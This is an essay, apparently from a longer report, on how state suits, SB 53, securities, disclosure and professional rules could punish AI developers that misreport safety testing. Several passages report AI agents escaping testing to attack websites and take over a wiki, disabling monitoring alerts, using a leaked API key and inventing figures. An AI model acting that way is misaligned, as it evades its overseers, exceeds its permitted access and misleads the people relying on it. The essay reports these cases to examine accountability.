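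The state's allegations about monitoring are stronger than its complaint that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with models and training them. Leaving out safeguards is common in safety testing, so it would not by itself contradict a promise of safe testing. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, KPBS reports. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring called for in its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. If the complaint and OpenAI's records support this, the state could compare a specific written promise with what the company did.

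In the introduction to the complaint, the state mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, but at trial it will need the exact words. "We monitor our agents" and "we monitor every agent at all times" would give readers quite different beliefs, and 80 losses of control would contradict the second far more clearly than the first.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that this included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. These steps could influence the remedy, but they do not rebut the charge that earlier statements were false. His complaint that the state has singled out OpenAI does not rebut it either. If other labs also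 lose control of their agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than they were, but it could still have misdescribed its own testing.

According to the Associated Press, the state notes that OpenAI later reported, in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This supports the claim that the monitoring was weak. But OpenAI published this embarrassing result itself, which makes it harder to argue that the company was still trying to hide the problem by then.

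The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. The dispute matters because the state would need internal documents to show what OpenAI's managers knew. The state could win its deception claim without the documents, but they would make a severe remedy easier to justify.

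California also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to internet users and institutions outweighs the social value of testing this way. It could win on this claim without proving that OpenAI misled anyone, but that judgment would not settle whether a misleading account of testing is unlawful.

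The state wants OpenAI to adopt new practices, surrender profits, and restore money or property it gained through unfair competition. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. Two OpenAI entities are named defendants. If the court counted one violation by each of them for each of 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one by each of them for every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total for a million customers would be $5 billion.

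The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a breach of it could support an "unlawful" claim.

Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies are building systems they cannot control, and cite the companies' own warnings as evidence. This is nearly the opposite of a deception case because the nonprofits describe the companies as frank about the danger, though frankness about AI in general would not excuse a false statement about a particular test. Since 2004 private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, have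 had to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, which may be an obstacle for the nonprofits. The software firm in the example could probably show this because it paid for the model, but a watchdog that had only read the system card probably could not.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and public nuisance law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and alleges that the company assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. The state says that ChatGPT has encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. It also alleges that advertisements showed ChatGPT handling health care and business decisions without disclosing that it can make mistakes.

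The suit names Sam Altman personally, alleging that he directed the company's safety policies and took part in or approved the deception. This could greatly strengthen deterrence, because a large company can treat a penalty as a business expense, but an executive who may have to answer for a claim personally has more reason to check it. Florida would still need to connect Altman to the specific statements and decisions.

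On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI under their own consumer laws. They accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's risks and exposing children to dangerous advice, and they want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices, according to TheWrap. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place. OpenAI responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it, the Associated Press reported.

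These nine suits mainly concern how a finished product treats its users. They could also affect safety testing, because a claim such as "safe for teenagers" implies that someone checked. If a court finds such a claim deceptive, developers would be wise to have test results that support any similar claim they make. But proving that ChatGPT gave a child dangerous advice would not prove that OpenAI misreported a test. For that, Florida and the others would need records showing that the company had tested for the problem and hidden the result, or had never tested for it.

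### What past settlements have required

A 2024 settlement suggests what a regulator can obtain when a company is accused of misstating how well its AI product performs. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and advertised an extremely low rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented facts. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and was not fined, but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

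Evolv Technologies sold AI weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. This settlement also imposed no fine, but it barred Evolv from making unsupported claims of this kind and gave certain schools the right to cancel their contracts.

Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, and anyone who wants to reuse the terms should check them against the orders. But the remedies would suit the example well. A settlement like the one with Pieces would require the developer to publish the version tested, the testers' hours and the meaning of "no serious concern". A settlement like the one with Evolv would let the software firm end its contract and move to another supplier, which might cost the developer more than a modest fine. The Evolv case also suggests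 that the developer could not defeat an FTC claim just by showing that its customer was an organisation.

### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

Consumer law protects people mainly as customers. SB 53 is more useful when a developer misleads the public at large, because its bans do not depend on a sale. They cover misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, about compliance with their own frameworks, the issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

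The penalty is narrower than the ban. As enacted, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.law) allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only against a large frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million would have counted as large under that version, but is not subject to the penalty now.

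California might be able to fill the gap with the Unfair Competition Law. A statement that SB 53 bans is unlawful no matter who makes it, and the Unfair Competition Law's "unlawful" branch exists to enforce other laws. SB 53 also preserves remedies under existing law. The smaller developer could object that this would let the state use one statute to impose a penalty that lawmakers chose to leave out of another. A court might accept that objection, but it would then have to explain why lawmakers banned the statement at all.

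Computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to a model counts toward the threshold, along with the first training run. A company could therefore publish a misleading claim in January about a model below the threshold, improve the model until it crossed the threshold in June, and break the law by repeating the claim.

The good-faith exception protects a developer that had good reason to believe a statement that turned out to be wrong. Suppose a company hires competent evaluators, gives them the final model and accurately reports that they found no way past its safeguards. If someone outside the company finds one a week later, the company can say that it believed the statement and had good reason to. It would lose that defence if its own staff had already found the same weakness and told the managers who approved the text. It might also lose the defence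 if those managers avoided asking about weaknesses.

Only the Attorney General can recover the SB 53 penalty, so a misled customer, a rival or a watchdog can complain to the state but can't collect anything under the act. The Attorney General's best evidence may come from inside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected breach of the act to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that, during the bill's passage, lawmakers removed contractors from these protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A red-teamer on a short contract may know what a system card left out but have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it.

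The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies that can face it, at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Several misleading statements could bring several penalties, but a developer with billions in revenue might still accept the total as the price of a successful launch.

### Securities law and Anthropic's share offering

US securities law also forbids companies, whether private or listed, to mislead people about material facts in connection with the sale of their shares. Investors could sue a developer that raised money by claiming to have run tests it never ran, even if it told customers nothing. Under the main anti-fraud rule, they would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. To win damages, they would also have to show that the false statement cost them money.

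The law is stricter when a company offers shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement, a long document about its business and risks. Anthropic filed a second amendment to its own on 10 November 2026, as Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs note. If a registration statement contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can generally sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false, so a careless sentence about red-teaming could be expensive even if everyone involved believed it. Once its shares are listed, a company must also report to investors regularly, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify its annual and quarterly reports.

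Companies protect themselves by listing what might go wrong. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. After such a blunt warning, an investor could hardly claim that the company had hidden the general danger. A warning protects a company less when it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. If a developer had already recorded several escapes from a test environment but wrote that its agents "could" escape, investors might reasonably conclude that no escapes had occurred.

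Securities law does little for anyone who does not own shares. A parent or hospital may rely on a false safety claim that has no effect on the share price. Conversely, SB 53 does not count lost share value towards the $1 billion in property damage that can make a risk catastrophic, so a misreported test could cost shareholders that much without meeting that threshold.

### Boasting and protected speech

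A developer might answer any of these claims by arguing that no sensible person would have relied on its words. Courts call such language puffery and generally do not treat it as deception. Florida's complaint quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI could reasonably argue was an obvious boast. But the complaint also quotes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. That sounds like a test result, so a court could ask which tasks, which humans and by how much.

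Statements about safety also range from vague to specific. "We take safety seriously" would usually be too vague to punish, whereas "outside experts tested the released model for 400 hours" is plainly a statement of fact. The phrases that California attributes to OpenAI fall between these. "Robust" can mean almost anything on its own, but a company that promises robust monitoring should at least be doing some monitoring. Context also matters, because a reader may skip over "thoroughly tested" in an advertisement but rely on the same words beneath a table of results in a system card.

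Unfortunately, the defence also rewards vague writing. A developer that merely calls its model "trustworthy" is much safer from a lawsuit than one that publishes exact test conditions, which critics can check. Investigators should therefore not treat every precise error as worse than a vague reassurance, because doing so would teach developers to stop being precise.

A developer may also argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about AI safety because the subject is a matter of public debate. The government has little power to punish mistakes in political argument, but misleading commercial speech, such as deceptive advertising, receives no constitutional protection. The outcome can therefore depend on whether a system card or a chief executive's essay counts as commercial speech.

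The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its products, and Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. The activist Marc Kasky sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company's factual claims were false. A narrow majority of the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech. The court considered who was speaking, whether the intended audience included customers, and whether the company was making factual claims about its own business.

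On that reasoning, most of a system card is commercial speech. The developer sells the model, its customers read the document, and the test results concern the developer's own product. A chief executive's essay arguing for slower AI development would be mostly political. But if the executive added, "our last model passed every outside test", that sentence could count as commercial even in a newspaper article, as Nike's letters to editors did.

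The objection to the ruling is serious because Nike's critics could make mistakes in the debate with little fear of a lawsuit, while Nike risked liability for its replies. A developer in the same position might stop answering questions about its tests, which would leave the public knowing less. But Nike knew far more about its factories than its critics did, and a developer likewise knows far more about its tests than readers who can't repeat them. If it could freely mislead those readers whenever a subject became controversial, they would lose protection on the questions that mattered most to them.

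The US Supreme Court agreed to hear *Nike v. Kasky* but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question, and the parties settled. The 2002 ruling still binds California courts, but not courts elsewhere. A state that sues over a misleading account will have the strongest case if it challenges a checkable statement about the developer's own tests rather than the developer's opinions about AI.

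### What each law leaves uncovered

| Law | Who can enforce it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | The FTC | Claims that would not affect a consumer's decision; usually any fine for a first violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Readers who were misled but lost nothing, unless a prosecutor acts; possibly conduct that lawmakers chose to permit |
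| Other states' consumer laws | Mainly state attorneys general, with rules on private suits that differ by state | Often, misleading claims unconnected with a sale to the state's residents |
| SB 53, false statements | The Attorney General, for the civil penalty | Developers below the computing threshold; risks that are serious but not catastrophic; any SB 53 penalty for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less; reasonable statements made in good faith |
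| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | People who do not invest in the developer; claims that would not matter to investors; many honest errors outside offering documents |

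## Imposing duties to disclose and correct

Laws against deception mostly apply to what a developer says, so a developer that keeps quiet about a failed test usually breaches none of them. One that does make a statement can dispute how a reasonable reader would have understood it. A disclosure duty narrows this gap by specifying in advance what the developer must disclose, to whom and by when, so that silence or an error is itself a breach.

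A law could require any developer that advertises outside testing to state which version the experts examined, how long they had, and any results that contradict theirs. The developer in the running example would have breached that law on the day it published. An official could prove the breach by comparing the published document with the test log, without debating what "no serious concern" means.

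### What a duty can require

Lawmakers can choose among several duties, which do different work:

- A duty to publish informs everyone who relies on the model, but gives the developer a reason to leave out anything sensitive.
- A duty to report to a regulator in confidence can produce franker documents, but customers never see them.
- A duty to report incidents begins with an event, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, whether or not the developer is about to release anything.
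- A duty to correct applies to a statement that the developer has already made and now knows to be wrong.
- A duty to keep records tells readers nothing directly, but without it a developer can delete the evidence of its other breaches.

American state laws have detailed requirements for publication and incident reporting, but few for correcting statements or keeping records. Under SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, a developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report but does not have to. The developer must keep, for five years, the unredacted version of anything it redacts, but it has no general duty to preserve test results.

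The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. The state replaced that text in March 2026, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary of the amended version by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no such duty.

### What four laws require on testing

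In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. A smaller frontier developer's report need only cover basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act does not define "extent", so a company might try to satisfy the requirement by naming the evaluators without saying how long they worked or which version of the model they tested.

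California's duty to report incidents is narrow too. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so it would probably have to fit that exception before OpenAI had to report it.

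New York's amended act, in force from 1 January 2027, copies most of this but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements by rule. That office could probably impose a duty to correct system cards without a new statute.

Illinois has gone further on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill also sets rules for publishing and retaining audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).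 An auditor with access to test logs could discover that outside experts had examined the wrong version. But an auditor checking compliance may not flag a statement that misleads readers without breaching the act.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the Act might cover the developer in the example. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including adversarially, and document the results for the EU's AI Office. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

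A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. OpenAI is a full signatory, and incident reports under the code go to regulators, not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Law | What it requires on testing | Main deadlines | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework and summarise risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement; they also send the state confidential summaries about internal use | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; internal-use summaries normally every three months | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
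| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework, transparency reports and a yearly independent audit | Incidents within 72 hours; framework and audit duties from 2028 | A civil penalty, with a separate maximum for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk test them and document the results for the AI Office | Under the code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

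The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the Illinois incident deadline, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the separate maximum penalty for repeat violations.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if a developer, intentionally or through negligence, gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The Commission has been able to impose these fines on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It reportedly sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic this year. If those requests were informal, they do not carry the same threat of a fine.

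This fine protects the Commission but not the developer's readers, because a company could answer every official question accurately and still publish a misleading system card.

### Telling the public one thing and a regulator another

Confidential reports can still help expose a misleading public account. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that courts may compare what they file under AI laws with what they tell investors and customers.

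The main example is a lawsuit over Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required the company to describe what had happened, and the full account became public only after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court allowed key claims to proceed. The judge compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found the differences large enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that the company had the state of mind required for fraud.

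An AI developer could similarly tell California in a confidential quarterly summary that agents had twice disabled its monitoring, then describe that monitoring as "robust" in its next system card. The summary would largely prove that managers knew about the failures, which an investigator with only the system card would have to prove some other way.

A developer's confidential report to a regulator can legitimately differ from its published report. For example, the regulator may need the exact wording of a jailbreak, which the developer should not publish. But the developer misleads the public if the published report leads readers to believe something that the confidential report contradicts.

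However, few people can make the comparison. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will anonymise its annual summary of incidents, so a watchdog may never learn that two accounts conflict. The state could reduce this problem cheaply by having an official compare each new system card with the developer's confidential filings, but SB 53 does not require this.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misaligned behaviour

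Some important failures don't fit any statutory category. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web concludes that the episode doesn't fit the EU code's categories cleanly, so OpenAI had a point in saying that clear standards were missing.

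On 16 September OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports.

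OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, which generally involve third parties. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but complex cases are the ones in which outsiders most need a deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have counted as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

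The framework is still an improvement. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The six reports published with the framework include details unflattering to OpenAI. In one case, a model found a leaked API key, a credential for someone else's software service, and used it to look for earnings figures. When it still could not find them, it invented them.

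The weakness is that OpenAI decides what qualifies. An outsider who sees six reports can't tell how many cases staff flagged, and OpenAI warned against using the reports to judge how often misalignment occurs. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if managers overrule them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), but that appeal stays inside the company. In NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction.

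The framework also concerns model behaviour, whereas a misleading account of testing is company conduct. OpenAI's announcement may contain a small example of such an account. It introduced the six reports as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the last six months, although the earliest incident happened in October 2025, eleven months before the announcement. Staff may have noticed the incident only later, or the sentence may be wrong. Probably nobody relied on it, but a duty to correct would need a rule for deciding which errors of this kind matter.

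### A model correction duty

US regulators have ordered companies to correct false impressions before. For decades the maker of Listerine advertised its mouthwash as a defence against colds. The FTC ordered it to state in about $10 million worth of future advertising that Listerine did not prevent them, and a federal appeals court largely upheld the order in *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977). But a correction that follows years of litigation is of little use to someone choosing an AI model this month. A standing duty could work as follows:

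- **Trigger:** The duty begins when anyone responsible for testing a model, or for approving a public account of the tests, learns of a fact that makes the account materially misleading. It does not matter whether the original statement was honest.
- **Deadline:** The developer posts a notice within five business days that it is reviewing the statement, and a full correction within 15. If continued reliance could cause death or serious injury, it warns customers within 24 hours.
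- **Prominence:** The correction appears at the top of the original document and wherever the developer repeated the claim. Business customers receive it directly. The original wording stays visible.
- **Content:** The developer quotes the faulty statement, explains what was wrong, and gives the version tested, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and the number of successes. It also states when it learned of the problem. It may withhold instructions that would help someone repeat an attack.

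The duty should apply to any developer that publishes claims about safety testing, with no computing threshold, because posting a correction costs little. OpenAI's targets of six and 12 business days suggest that a large company can meet the deadlines.

In the example, the developer already knew about the 12 successful attempts when it published, so the 15-business-day deadline would run from publication. Within that time, the developer would have had to tell the software firm that the experts had examined an earlier version for two days, and that staff had defeated the final version's safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts. The firm might still have built its tutoring product, but with its own filter.

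Developers will object that every correction invites a lawsuit. The objection has some merit, since a company that expects punishment for admitting an error will look for reasons to call the error immaterial. The law could therefore waive the fine for an honest or careless mistake if the developer corrects it promptly and completely. A developer that knew its statement was false should still face the fine, and customers should still be able to claim compensation for losses they suffered before the correction.

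### What trial registration teaches

Medical regulation has long required organisations to report unwelcome test results. Under a 2007 US law, sponsors of many drug and device trials must declare in advance the main outcome they will measure, and register each trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They generally must post results within a year of finishing data collection on that outcome.

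*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their trials. The drop fits the theory that researchers had previously chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data, though other changes in medicine could explain part of it.

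Enforcement has been much weaker. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported results for about 64% of the trials that were due, and about 41% on time. The Food and Drug Administration can seek penalties of $10,000 or more a day from sponsors that stay in breach, but it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in 2021. By 2024 it had sent a handful and fined nobody.

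The model correction duty could be neglected in the same way. Medicine's registry is public, so academics can count the late results even when the regulator does nothing. AI developers should likewise file dated corrections in a public register. It could also help to give developers a reason to comply that does not depend on officials, as medical journals did for researchers in 2005 when they began to require registration as a condition of publication. A daily penalty that starts automatically would help too. New York will charge large developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement, but only after notice and a hearing.

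Registering every test would suit AI less well than it suits drug trials. A drug trial follows a fixed protocol for years, whereas red-teamers improvise and may try hundreds of ideas in a week. They might try fewer if they had to register each one. A better rule would require developers to register only the tests they plan to cite in public, recording the model version, the measure and the passing score before each test begins.

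### How disclosure fails

A company can comply with a disclosure duty without telling readers anything useful. SB 53 requires "summaries", and a summary can be so general that nothing in it is false. Redaction creates a similar problem, although California requires companies to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can still demand it.

Too much disclosure can also hide information. A developer that works in California, New York, Illinois and Europe may have to report the same incident to four sets of officials on different timetables. California and New York limit the duplication by accepting the same transparency report. System cards also keep getting longer, and customers would gain more from a standard table of test conditions on the first page.

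The most damaging way for companies to respond to a ban on false statements is to say less. In the Cruise case, the court let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, which has a technical definition, but not over the vaguer claim that they were "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues conclude that plain, nontechnical language is safer for companies because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. This is sensible advice to a client, but it means the law rewards vagueness, as it does through the puffery defence. A ban on false statements can't prevent this, so lawmakers also need to require companies to disclose specific facts and treat leaving one out as a breach.

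### The compelled-speech objection

Developers could argue that such a requirement violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually review compelled speech strictly, but they allow more room for factual disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was factual and uncontroversial and the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. States can't impose disclosure rules that are unjustified or unduly burdensome.

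The developers' best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and how they moderated such content. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because it compelled companies to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children. A developer could argue that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is just as controversial, and that the state can't force it to publish an opinion about it.

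The reply is that a test record states facts rather than opinions. "Experts examined an earlier version for two days" is an undisputed description of the developer's own product. In March 2026, a federal judge took a similar view of a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about training data. Pao and colleagues report that the judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction against the requirement, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. xAI has appealed, and the ruling does not finally decide the case.

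The reply works well for the model correction duty, which requires only facts and applies only to claims that the developer chose to make. It works less well for SB 53's requirement to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, because an assessment includes judgement. California can answer that developers make these assessments under frameworks they wrote themselves, so the state is not imposing its own categories on them. Courts are most likely to uphold the correction duty, but it is also the easiest to escape, because a developer that publishes no claims has nothing to correct. Lawmakers who want to cover developers that make no claims will have to accept more legal risk.

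### Whistleblowers as a check on false disclosure

All these duties depend on documents that the developer writes about itself. A regulator may have no reason to doubt a false report, but an employee who ran a test will notice if the report omits it.

SB 53 protects risk-management employees who report concerns to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporter monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This makes it harder for directors who receive the reports to claim later that they weren't told about a problem.

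The act protects employees only if they reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It does not protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports an account that is merely misleading, on a subject outside the act. California's older whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, is broader and covers reports to the government of a suspected breach of any state or federal statute, at companies of any size. The staff in the example could rely on it if they reasonably believed that the document broke consumer law. Neither law is designed to protect an employee who goes straight to a journalist.

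Illinois included protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York dropped them from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there must rely on general employment law. The EU AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Companies also have internal rules, such as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which invites reports about AI safety and treats retaliation as misconduct. But an employee whose complaint concerns the company's leadership may reasonably prefer to report to an outside authority.

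Whistleblowers can also be wrong. For example, a tester may not know that colleagues later repeated a failed test. Officials should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to inspect the test log, which they can do only if the developer has kept it.

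## How professions punish dishonesty that is not illegal

Laws on deception and disclosure mostly penalise the developer as a company, so the manager who approved a misleading statement may face no penalty. If that manager were a doctor or a lawyer, a professional body could take away their right to practise without proving they had committed an offence.

The power to punish legal dishonesty comes from the licence, and a regulator or court sets the standards that licence holders must meet. A disciplinary panel decides whether the public can still trust someone with the work, so it can punish them for lying even if the lie was not a crime.

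### Lawyers and the duty of honesty

The American Bar Association (ABA, 2024) lists several kinds of professional misconduct in Model Rule 8.4, which states can adopt as binding. Paragraph (b) covers criminal acts that reflect badly on a lawyer's honesty or fitness. Paragraph (c) covers "conduct involving dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation" and does not mention crime.

The rule also applies outside legal work. ACC (2025), a set of ethics materials for companies' in-house lawyers, says it binds anyone who wants to keep a law licence, whether or not they are practising. A lawyer can breach it by hiding assets in a private dispute or cheating in academic work, according to *§10.2 RPC 8.4(b), (c)*, a commentary on the rule. The commission that drafted the model rules advised dropping this one, but the ABA's House of Delegates kept it.

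Some people at AI developers are therefore already subject to professional discipline. Suppose a staff lawyer at the developer in the running example knew that colleagues had defeated the final model's safeguards, but still approved the words "no serious concern". The lawyer could face a complaint under paragraph (c) even though SB 53 does not cover the model. A lawyer who had never seen the results would probably be safe, because an innocent mistake is not usually dishonesty. No equivalent rule applies to the engineer who drafted the sentence.

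In the English case *Bolton v Law Society* (1994), a tribunal suspended a solicitor for two years for misusing money entrusted to him, even though it accepted that he had not been dishonest. A lower court thought a fine was enough, but the Court of Appeal sided with the tribunal. Sir Thomas Bingham, one of the country's most senior judges, warned that solicitors who show "anything less than complete integrity, probity and trustworthiness" must expect severe sanctions, as quoted in Kingsley Napley's *Is it time to re-visit Bolton?* (2018).

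He reasoned that the public need well-founded confidence in any solicitor they instruct, according to a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. A disciplinary tribunal therefore gives less weight than a criminal court would to remorse or family hardship. This can be hard on the solicitor, who may lose a career partly to protect the reputation of colleagues. But clients can rarely check a solicitor's work themselves, just as readers of a system card can rarely check a developer's safety testing. One developer's misleading report could also make those readers doubt another developer's accurate one.

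*Wingate v SRA* (2018) established that a solicitor can lack integrity without being dishonest. A law firm partner had signed a loan agreement knowing that he could not meet its terms, because he assumed that a separate spoken agreement would replace it, according to Fieldfisher's *Wingate and Evans v SRA; SRA v Malins [2018] EWCA Civ 366*. The tribunal found that he had lacked integrity. The Court of Appeal said that everyone should be honest, but that integrity means following the ethical standards of one's own profession, according to the paraphrase in Capsticks' *Court of Appeal confirms integrity is a more nebulous concept than honesty* (2018). The court gave the example of a solicitor in negotiations, who must take more care not to mislead than people do in ordinary conversation.

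A duty of this kind would cover statements that are literally true but misleading. A tester who wrote "we found no evidence" after searching for one afternoon might honestly defend every word, yet still have taken too little care over what readers would believe. But a panel could call almost any poor judgment a lack of integrity. The court tried to prevent this by ruling out unrealistically high standards and tying integrity to the profession's own ethics, which only works if the profession has agreed on what those ethics are.

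### From complaint to appeal

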